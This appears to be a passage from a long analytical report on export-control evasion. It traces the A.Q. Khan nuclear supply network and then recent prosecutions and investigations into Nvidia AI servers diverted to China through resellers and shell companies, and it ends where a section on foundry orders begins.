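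How intelligence agencies penetrated the network is still mostly secret. According to *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), George Tenet, then director of the CIA, spoke in 2004 of "daring operations over several years" that uncovered front companies, finances and factories on three continents. The best-known informants are three Swiss engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, but accounts differ on when they began cooperating. Friedrich told a Swiss court that he made the first contact himself and brought in his sons later. *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* (Albright and Rietz) dates the family's million-dollar contract with a CIA front company to 18 June 2003. Three days later, according to a Swiss parliamentary report described by Swissinfo, six CIA agents came to Marco with what they said was a search warrant and persuaded him to cooperate.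 But American intelligence sources told the journalist Douglas Frantz that the CIA had recruited Urs as early as 2000 (Expatica).

The date matters because Urs supervised production at SCOPE as a consultant from April 2002. If Frantz's sources are right, the CIA had an informant in the factory from his first day there and let the parts leave anyway. If Friedrich is right, the agency hired the family only a few months before the end, and its earlier knowledge came from somewhere else. Urs has also said that he sabotaged equipment, but this is hard to check because the family refused to tell the Swiss judges in any detail what it had done for the Americans.

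### Whether to watch or to stop it

Tenet argued for waiting because an early arrest would "just pull off the top" of the network and let it grow back. This was reasonable, since Khan's suppliers competed with and could replace one another, and in 2000 the agencies did not yet know who they all were. The agencies also had no obvious way to stop Khan. He was a national hero with official protection, and after September 2001 the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. *Shopping for Bombs* (Corera, 2006) describes a vigorous debate between American and British officials, who considered blowing up plants in Malaysia and decided against it. The officials also had to persuade other governments to trust their intelligence.

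The case against waiting is that Khan kept supplying his customers in the meantime. Apart from the P-1 centrifuges, nearly everything Libya got from him, including the bomb documents, arrived after April 2000. A senior Western security official told the press in January 2004 that there was "no point" in collecting intelligence unless someone acted on it (Zawya (2004)).

Nearly all of the hardware was recovered, because Libya handed it over. Iran's last known contact with the network was in 1999, so waiting after 2000 probably made little difference in Iran's case. The designs are a bigger worry. Corera reports that members of the network began copying them onto CDs in Dubai in 2002, when both agencies were already watching. The IAEA noted in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form. Nobody knows how many copies exist.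 Albright and Rietz mention a suspicion that the Tinners still had some in 2012.

So the delay did little harm through the spread of equipment, but it may have done a good deal through the spread of knowledge. That little harm came from equipment was partly luck, since the agencies could not have known in 2000 that their main target would give everything up. By January 2003 the British were worried about how much progress Libya might make, and they came to think it too dangerous to let Khan continue.

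The earlier delay is harder to defend. Albright and Hinderstein argue that the United States and its allies had many hints in the 1980s and 1990s and often put other priorities first. Iran got its drawings and parts in those years. Collins and Frantz make a similar but less well-supported argument in *Fallout*, where they accuse the CIA of looking away for more than 25 years. That accusation is too sweeping for the period after 2000.

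### The BBC China

Libya had been talking to the CIA and MI6 for months before any ship was stopped. In March 2003, as the Iraq war was about to begin, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told the British that they wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons. President Bush assigned the talks to Stephen Kappes, a senior CIA officer. Kappes met the Libyans in April, May and August, and Gaddafi himself in September, but the Libyans would not accept inspections.

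That autumn the agencies learned that the German-owned *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. They contacted the German authorities and the shipping company, and a US Navy ship escorted the vessel to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. Tobey dates its arrival at Taranto, in southern Italy, to 3 October. The authorities there removed five 40-foot containers, which the ship's papers listed as "used machine parts". This was SCOPE's fourth shipment (RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*). Accounts usually say the cargo contained parts for about 1,000 centrifuges. That roughly fits the Malaysian police's count of the pieces, if each centrifuge needed more than one of some types.

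Four days later a British officer told the Libyans what was in the containers. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. They also finally agreed to let American and British experts in. During the first visit, from 19 to 29 October, the Libyans admitted only part of what they had. Kappes confronted them with more evidence in November, and in December the Libyans showed the experts the bomb documents. On 16 December diplomats spent six hours in London getting the Libyans to agree to name each type of weapon. Tony Blair telephoned Gaddafi two days later, and on 19 December Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons.

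The seizure seems to have ended the stalling over inspections, though it did not start this process. Gaddafi had other reasons to settle. He wanted foreign investment and an end to Libya's isolation, the invasion of Iraq may have frightened him, and his centrifuge programme was going badly. Saif later said the Americans' discretion about the ship had convinced his father that they did not mean to humiliate him.

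Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, attributed the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), a new agreement among states to stop such cargoes, but Tenet wrote that it had "almost nothing to do with that program". Tobey, a former official in the Bush administration, seems roughly right to think that the agencies would have stopped the ship anyway but found it easier because Germany and Italy had both joined the PSI.

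### Khan's confession and a missed container

Bush and Tenet wanted Musharraf to act against Khan before the seizure alerted him. On 25 September 2003 Tenet went to Musharraf's hotel suite in New York and laid out Pakistani centrifuge drawings that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. He presented the matter as treason because he thought Pakistanis would mind the theft of their secrets more than the spread of nuclear weapons. Musharraf thanked him and said he would take care of it.

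Four months later, in early 2004, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told Musharraf that Washington was about to make its evidence public. Pakistan then detained Khan, who offered the nation his "deepest regrets and unqualified apologies" on television on 4 February. Musharraf pardoned him the next day on the condition that he stay in his house in Islamabad. Pakistan would not hand him over to anyone, and the CIA and the IAEA could send him questions only through the Pakistani authorities. Corera thinks Khan got these terms partly because he had smuggled compromising information out of the country as insurance.

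In March 2004 another container of P-2 parts reached Libya. It had been on the *BBC China* at Taranto but had "escaped the attention" of the authorities who searched the ship, according to an IAEA report quoted in the Mail & Guardian. The parts came from Turkey by way of Dubai, and Libya told the IAEA about them (Business Recorder). They did no harm, because Libya was already giving up its equipment. But the agencies had studied this supply chain for more than three years and still missed the container while the ship was in port. Libyan officials told the IAEA that some of the parts Libya had ordered never arrived, Arms Control Today reported.

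The seizure also alerted the rest of the network. Albright and Hinderstein report that some members are thought to have destroyed important evidence. In South Africa, someone allegedly received a text message that read "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all" (Mail & Guardian (2006)). The "bird" was the uranium-handling system that Tradefin had built for Libya, and police found it intact in September 2004. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, the system could serve 1,000 centrifuges and would have allowed Libya to make several bombs a year, though at the output usually assumed for a P-2 centrifuge, the figure is closer to one.

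### What happened to the members

Albright and Rietz put the number of key people in the network at more than 50. Few of them ever stood trial.

| Person | Role | Proceedings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Head of the network | Pakistan never charged him | Pardon, then several years of house arrest |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Organised Libya's order from Dubai | Malaysia held him under its internal security law without charge | Four years in detention |
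| Friedrich Tinner | Supplier since the 1970s | Guilty plea under the War Material Act, Swiss Federal Criminal Court, 2012 | Two years, suspended |
| Urs Tinner | Consultant at SCOPE | Same | 50 months, already served |
| Marco Tinner | Ran the family firm's accounts | Same | 41 months, already served |
| Gotthard Lerch | Responsible for Libya's uranium-handling system | Germany; a first trial collapsed in 2006 | Five and a half years, of which he served two |
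| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Worked with Lerch in South Africa | Convicted in South Africa | Terms of up to 18 years, in practice five years of mostly house arrest |
| Johan Meyer | Head of Tradefin | Arrested in South Africa in 2004 | His testimony led to other arrests |
| Henk Slebos | Dutch supplier to Pakistan | Dutch trial for illegal exports, 2005; appeal, 2009 | 18 months, six of them suspended |

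The Tinner brothers' sentences are as reported in Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail*. Albright and Rietz give Marco's sentence as 2.4 years, but this is probably a mistake, since they also say it matched the time he had served, which was about 41 months. No one prosecuted Peter Griffin, SCOPE's managers or the Libyan officials, and a case in Turkey was still unfinished in 2012.

Prosecutors often could not show in court what the intelligence agencies knew. Corera says the agencies did not want to share their evidence, and there were complaints about American secrecy in particular. Prosecutors also had to prove that a supplier knew what a part was for, and a defendant could say he thought he was working for the Libyan oil industry. In Malaysia, the law did not control the parts. Khan, the most important witness, was out of their reach in Pakistan.

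The Swiss case had all of these troubles, and the Swiss government also destroyed evidence. Prosecutors opened an investigation in October 2004. The United States pressed Switzerland to treat the Tinners leniently and not to pursue the CIA's agents. In the summer of 2007 the government refused to authorise charges over the family's work for foreign services, and in November it secretly ordered officials to destroy the seized material. The Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011) confirms that none of the original drives survive. Albright and Rietz put the loss at about 900,000 files. The government may have had some reason to destroy bomb designs, but Albright and Rietz think it mainly hoped that the case would collapse. The case survived because foreign governments, the IAEA and various Swiss archives had kept copies of important records.

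The judges accepted the plea bargain reluctantly. They had evidence that the Tinners had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, of which 22.5 million came from Tahir. They concluded that the family had worked for the CIA mainly for money and from fear of what would happen if it refused. They also said the penalties were too light, especially for Friedrich, whom they considered the ringleader. But with so much evidence gone, they thought all three might go free after a full trial.

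The sentences make it doubtful that the verdict will deter others, though Albright and Rietz, whose institute had assisted the prosecutors, believe it will. The two brothers, who had helped to expose the network, spent about as long in custody as Tahir and longer than Lerch. Friedrich, who had drawn them into it, spent five months. Corera argues more convincingly that a year or two in prison is a weak deterrent when a contract can be worth millions.

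### New rules

SCOPE could make centrifuge parts legally because Malaysia had no law covering them and did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 to close such gaps. It requires every member state to outlaw helping private groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to maintain effective export controls. Albright and Hinderstein expected it to work unevenly. Some developing countries resented that these duties were imposed on them rather than negotiated in a treaty, and others lacked the staff to enforce them.

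Two of the states that had hosted the network eventually passed export-control laws, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act covers brokers and goods in transit as well as exports. Such a law would have given officials grounds to question Tahir's shipments if they had examined them.

In May 2004 the Suppliers Group responded to the network's use of unlisted goods by agreeing that all its members should have a catch-all control, which many already had. This does little about the more embarrassing problem that two members, Turkey and South Africa, had workshops making equipment for Libya. Companies there could buy from other member countries with almost no checks on what the goods were for, because their own governments were supposed to do the checking.

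The PSI was meant to help governments stop shipments faster. Before it, Tobey writes, American officials often tracked a shipment but could not stop it, because the goods moved faster than the diplomacy. Members now agree in advance whom to call and what each may do under its own laws. The initiative has no treaty or headquarters. It also cannot stop a container that nobody knows about, as the one from Turkey showed.

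Ordinary IAEA inspections had concentrated on the sites and material that a country declared, so Libya and Iran could hide the rest. To address this weakness, the agency introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The Khan affair added to the pressure on governments to sign it, and Libya did so in March 2004. But a state can also stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in 2006 and, after resuming it under the 2015 nuclear deal, again in 2021.

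The protocol requires states to report exports of specially designed nuclear equipment. Albright and Hinderstein point out that smugglers will not declare such goods truthfully, and that reports on dual-use goods would be more useful. A buyer of dual-use goods often gets a real licence by giving a false story, which leaves a record inspectors can compare with others. The agency has since set up a unit to study trade and procurement data, but it still relies largely on what governments and companies volunteer. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, wanted a binding treaty on export controls, but governments never agreed to one.

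### Buying after Khan

According to a National Defense University study summarised in BASIC's *Other unknown smuggling networks evidently exist*, the arrests probably slowed the trade, but other networks remained. No one is publicly known to have offered a complete enrichment plant since. This is hard to credit to the reforms, because very few people ever had a plant to sell and the most important buyers no longer needed one.

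Iran went on buying individual items by familiar methods. In 2016 a federal court in Boston sentenced Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, to nine years in prison for helping to send Iran more than 1,000 American-made pressure sensors, which centrifuge plants use to monitor the gas. His suppliers had obtained US export licences by naming Chinese companies as the customers. His sentence was much heavier than those most of Khan's associates received, but the sensors had already reached Iran.

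North Korea expanded its enrichment plants despite UN sanctions that ban nearly all nuclear trade with it. A UN panel of experts investigated how the country got its supplies until Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024.

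## Nvidia servers sent to China through resellers and shell companies

Smugglers of AI servers often needed no export licence for the first leg of the journey, unlike Sihai Cheng's suppliers, who needed licences for their pressure sensors and got them by naming a false customer. Until November 2026, when BIS extended its licensing rules to more of Southeast Asia, an American company could usually send Nvidia's best chips to a non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. A buyer who sent the chips on to China then only had to make it look as if they were still there.

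Most of the evidence about this trade comes from American prosecutors. Their indictments contain allegations, and only some defendants have admitted anything.

### Super Micro's servers

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice-president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The charges refer to the company only as a "U.S. manufacturer". Super Micro said it was not a defendant and had cooperated with investigators, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters.

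The scheme depended on a Southeast Asian company posing as the customer. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang told its executives to order servers in the company's name. Super Micro assembled many of the machines in the United States, sent them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer from there. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly wrote false records that named the buyer as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

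The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no figure for the rest of the two years. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods. Much of the rest may also have gone to China, since prosecutors say that servers the buyer was supposed to be storing had already left. The rush may have come when it did because of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited shipments to Southeast Asia from 15 May 2025 if the Trump administration had not dropped it.

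Super Micro's compliance staff checked on the servers in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 of them at the buyer's premises, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at non-working replicas, thousands of which the defendants had put there. According to the indictment, one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer.

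The Commerce Department then arranged its own inspection. On 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, warehouse cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies. When the inspectors came, Sun allegedly answered their questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Both times, the inspectors seem mainly to have matched boxes and serial numbers to a list. That would catch a buyer who had emptied the warehouse, but not one who had left convincing server cases with the right stickers. Switching on a random sample would probably have exposed the fraud in minutes, though that requires power, cooling and someone who knows what the servers should do.

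Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). He admitted four counts, one more than he originally faced. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that they include conspiracy to obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November and says it requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan, and US authorities consider him a fugitive.

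Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but weaker evidence against Liaw, who may well argue that he didn't know where the servers were going. If the charges are true, one of Super Micro's founders directed a fraud against the company's compliance department, and he would have known which documents it wanted to see.

### Smaller American cases

The deception in Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston-based investigation, began inside the United States, whereas in the Super Micro case a foreign company posed as the customer. Alan Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports (MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025)). Between October 2024 and May 2025, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using shipping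 papers that misdescribed the goods and hid the recipients.

Prosecutors have charged two other men, Fanyue Gong of Brooklyn and Benlin Yuan of Ontario, with taking part in what they call a "sophisticated smuggling network", according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Gong and his associates allegedly told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent brand, so that the boxes could leave the country as ordinary computer parts. The authorities seized chips and cash worth more than $50 million.

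The Justice Department announced all this on 8 December 2025. On the same day President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Hsu's exports had no licence, so the new policy would not have made them legal, but it has complicated at least one prosecution. Kenneth Hoyt, a Houston judge, ordered prosecutors in an Nvidia smuggling case to produce private White House communications about China policy. These could have helped the defence, because jurors may wonder why someone should go to prison for selling chips that the president was letting others sell. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that Hoyt withdrew the order and delayed the trial in June 2026.

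Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never completed a property deal, and prosecutors say its real business was buying chips for China. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names four defendants, all living in the United States, and covers the period from September 2023 to November 2025. They allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and received about $3.9 million from Chinese accounts. Agents stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The sums are much smaller than Super Micro's, but the case shows how little a front company needs. A seller who looked up Janford would have found a registered American business, although a property company is an unusual buyer of data-centre chips.

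An ordinary inspection helped investigators in a case from El Monte, near Los Angeles. Two Chinese nationals allegedly used a small company there to export chips worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025). The shipments were addressed to Singapore and Malaysia, and the paperwork looked valid. But when the company said that servers worth more than $28 million were for a customer in Singapore, an American export officer there could find neither the servers nor the customer at the address given. According to the criminal complaint, payment came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, and never from the freight companies that received the goods.

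In a fifth American case, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand (Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*).

Taiwan has also brought a case. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port near Taipei, indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than any Reuters lists from the Super Micro indictment. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China, an unusually precise figure. American prosecutors tend to give the value of what a scheme bought or shipped, which makes it hard to tell how much of it arrived.

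EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, while the five schemes described here involve charges against 15 people and one company. The difference may only reflect how one counts the separate Houston filings. More importantly, the cases are at different stages. Hsu and Sun have admitted guilt, and EconoTimes reports that courts have entered some judgments and, in one case, excluded key evidence. The remaining charges are still only allegations.

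### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International imported far more Nvidia hardware than the buyer in the Super Micro case ordered, but nobody has charged it. It was incorporated in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, and took its present name in March 2023. By November 2025 it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Bloomberg called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed runs data centres and rents out their computing power, and it describes itself on its website as an Nvidia cloud partner.

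Suspicions about the company became public in October 2025. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about chips reaching China "through a network of shell companies and subsidiaries". The government said little about it for another year. Then, on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) set out the main dates:

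- 2024: Commerce opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
- May 2025: its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. In the same month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive.
- After the inspection: the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open.

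The two departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but have not said that any occurred. A week later BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. In its notice, quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. Such a finding requires much less evidence than a criminal conviction, and the wording would cover even a company that had never moved chips to China.

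One of the six other companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese internet group Alibaba. It had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed that is also on the list. Officials therefore seem interested in who paid for the chips as well as where they went.

Singapore is conducting a separate investigation under its own laws. Its police looked into suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and the government has barred her from returning. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed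 probe continues* (Wong, 2026) reports that, according to the prime minister, Singapore is also helping the United States enforce its export controls.

Singapore does not treat a breach of American export rules as a crime in itself, so its police investigate whether someone lied to a supplier. Singapore had already used this approach in February 2025, when prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server companies about who would end up with the machines. The case involved servers worth about $390 million.

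Malaysia, where three of the listed companies are based, has stepped up its inquiries too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The article also mentions charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips, under the catch-all provision in its Strategic Trade Act of 2010.

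Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its business is "legitimate and lawful". It says it has cooperated with the Commerce Department and hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory its chips (Cheong (2026), in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). A good inventory could settle a great deal by showing whether the company has several billion dollars' worth of servers. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case are a reason to have someone inspect the machines while they are running.

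### What Nvidia knew about its customer

Nvidia sold to Megaspeed for about two years before it stopped. Suppliers are supposed to look for warning signs in their customers, and Congress is now asking how carefully Nvidia did so.

Huang's account has become more cautious. On 1 December he told two House committees in writing that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In the statement he prepared for the Senate two days later, he wrote only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that the second version could remain true even if investigators prove that chips were diverted.

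Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has asked for the letters Commerce sent to the company, which would show what officials had told it and when. According to the joint statement, Nvidia knew by May 2025 at the latest that investigators were interested in Megaspeed, and it stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks. It is still unclear why a company with so little history could become the region's biggest buyer without causing more concern, given that Nvidia had plenty of lawyers and sales records.

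### The limits on Commerce's investigators

The New York Times, relying largely on unnamed officials, reported in November 2026 that the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed was well advanced when it suddenly stopped (Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026)). The officials said that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and told them he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) adds that investigators then had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler, and that Commerce has not said who gave the order.

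Officially, the Commerce Department halted its Megaspeed inquiry because the Justice Department asked it to (EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026)). Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. Prosecutors often ask an agency to stand back once a case becomes criminal, so the handover alone is not suspicious. The rule about contacting Nvidia, if reported correctly, is harder to explain that way. A supplier's sales records are the obvious place to look for diverted chips, and investigators will ask for them less often if they need a political appointee's approval.

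The complaints go beyond Megaspeed. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports that department investigators turned to the FBI because, as one source put it, "cases died inside Commerce". These sources may have grievances of their own, and nobody has published an order to drop a case. But BIS does not seem to have acted with much urgency. Its agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, and it added the company to the Entity List 17 months later, two weeks after the Times story. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

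### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without bringing them into China. It opens an account with a data centre in a country such as Malaysia and uploads its software and training data. The chips there train the AI model, and the company downloads it. Even a very large model fits on one or two ordinary hard drives.

People can carry data that is too bulky to send over the internet. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and the engineers used them to train a model to take home. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and probably nobody had broken American law.

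This was legal because BIS had long held that the export rules did not cover selling computing time. But in May 2025 the agency warned that a data centre might need a licence if it knew that a customer from China was training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Data centres could keep renting to ordinary commercial customers without a licence until November 2026, when large rentals began to require one.

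A Chinese company could also try to own the chips abroad through a subsidiary, which the rules covered less clearly. On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department published guidance saying that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even if the affiliate receiving them is in another country (Financial News' *U.S. Department of Commerce Moves to Block Circumvention Exports* (2026)). According to a Reuters report reposted by MEXC, the guidance suggested that Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips had been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. An anonymous paper circulating in Washington, dated two days before the guidance, warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened".

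In practice, renting and owning can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a Chinese company lends a Malaysian company the money to buy a thousand servers, then rents all of them for as long as they last. The Malaysian company owns the servers, but the Chinese company gets nearly everything it would get from buying them itself. An official could reasonably call the Malaysian company a front, though it would be just as reasonable for that company to call the Chinese company a good customer.

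Megaspeed's huge imports are ambiguous for the same reason. A company would buy far more chips than its own region seemed to need whether it meant to smuggle them into China or to serve Chinese customers from Malaysia, which was mostly legal at the time. One can tell which kind of company Megaspeed was from the location of the servers, but not from the customer list.

When a Chinese customer rents chips, the owner can see how much computing the customer uses, and a government can have the account closed. Smuggled chips keep working for whoever has them. This may help to explain why smugglers used dummy servers and hair dryers even while renting was allowed. Some buyers, such as the armed forces, would also not want their data in a foreign data centre.

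### How many chips were smuggled

No one has counted the smuggled chips, so published totals depend heavily on assumptions. The most careful estimate is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist relied on reported deals and market evidence, and the range is wide because they had to guess at so much. Resellers may exaggerate their stock to journalists, and several may advertise the same servers, but many other deals go unnoticed.

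The Financial Times used a narrower method, examining dozens of sales contracts and company filings and talking to people involved in the trade. In July 2025 it reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its export controls that April. The figure counts only deals the newspaper could document.

The Super Micro indictment, unsealed eight months later, makes the newspaper's figure more believable. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks, within the three months the newspaper's figure covers, so one scheme could account for half of the total.

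To compare these figures, the dollar amounts have to be turned into chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's leading chips cost very roughly $300,000 to $500,000 in these years, and a single chip perhaps $25,000 to $40,000. On that basis the Financial Times' $1 billion comes to 16,000 to 27,000 chips, and the criminal cases look like this:

| Scheme | What prosecutors allege or defendants have admitted | Approximate number of chips |
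|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, diversion with a stated value | At least $510 million of servers in spring 2025 | 8,000 to 14,000 |
| Super Micro, everything the buyer ordered | About $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 | 40,000 to 67,000 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of chips, including attempted exports | 4,000 to 6,400 |
| El Monte | Tens of millions of dollars' worth | A few thousand at most |
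| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s that reached China | 400 |
| Keelung | 74 servers that reached China | About 600 |

The cases add up to roughly 14,000 to 25,000 chips, counting only the Super Micro servers that prosecutors have valued as diverted, or about 45,000 to 80,000 if everything the Southeast Asian buyer ordered went to China. Even the higher estimate covers several years and is well below Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024 alone. Prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade if that median is about right, but much of it if the true number was near the bottom of their range. The size of the Super Micro case makes the very bottom of the range look too low, at least for 2025.

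At the same prices, Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports would be about 74,000 to 123,000 chips, more than in all the criminal cases combined. No authority has said that any of these chips went to China, so the present evidence does not justify adding them to a smuggling total. But an estimate that leaves them out could be far too low.

By May 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips for China, about six times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for a year of smuggling. But none of them were as powerful as the B200s and B300s in the recent criminal cases, so smugglers could still supply better chips than buyers could get under licence.

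### Nvidia's position

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and that Nvidia's largest systems are difficult to hide because they weigh nearly two tonnes. When the Financial Times published its figures two months later, Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because it services and supports only authorised ones.

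Both arguments are partly right about the biggest systems, which fill a whole rack and need special cooling, but they are much weaker for the eight-chip servers in most of these cases. A few workers can lift one of these servers into an unmarked box, and a competent data-centre team can run it without Nvidia's help. Buyers in China evidently thought they were worth buying, since they allegedly bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in a few weeks.

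Huang has since dropped the claim that there was no evidence. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards.

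Nvidia may well have complied with the law. It sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, and the law generally holds a seller responsible for a later diversion only if the seller knew or had reason to know about it. Nvidia is not a defendant in any of the American prosecutions described here. But the rule also gives a seller some reason not to ask too many questions, and Nvidia was paid for a chip whether or not it stayed in Malaysia. On 30 November the company announced a new senior compliance post, whose holder will report to the board and to Huang.

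## Foundry orders and factory equipment for blacklisted Chinese firms

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, sells its own AI processors under the name Ascend, so it needs a foundry more than it needs smuggled Nvidia servers. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American technology. TSMC, which had made the first Ascend 910, stopped shipping to Huawei that September. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart the newer Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

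### An order in Sophgo's name

A foundry can make a chip without knowing what it is for. It gives customers the design rules for a manufacturing process, such as the smallest gap it can print between two wires. The customer's engineers lay out the circuit within those rules and send back a file of shapes, one set for each layer of the chip. The foundry checks that it can print the shapes, makes the masks that carry the patterns, and starts processing wafers. It may then send the finished wafers to a packaging company the customer chooses.

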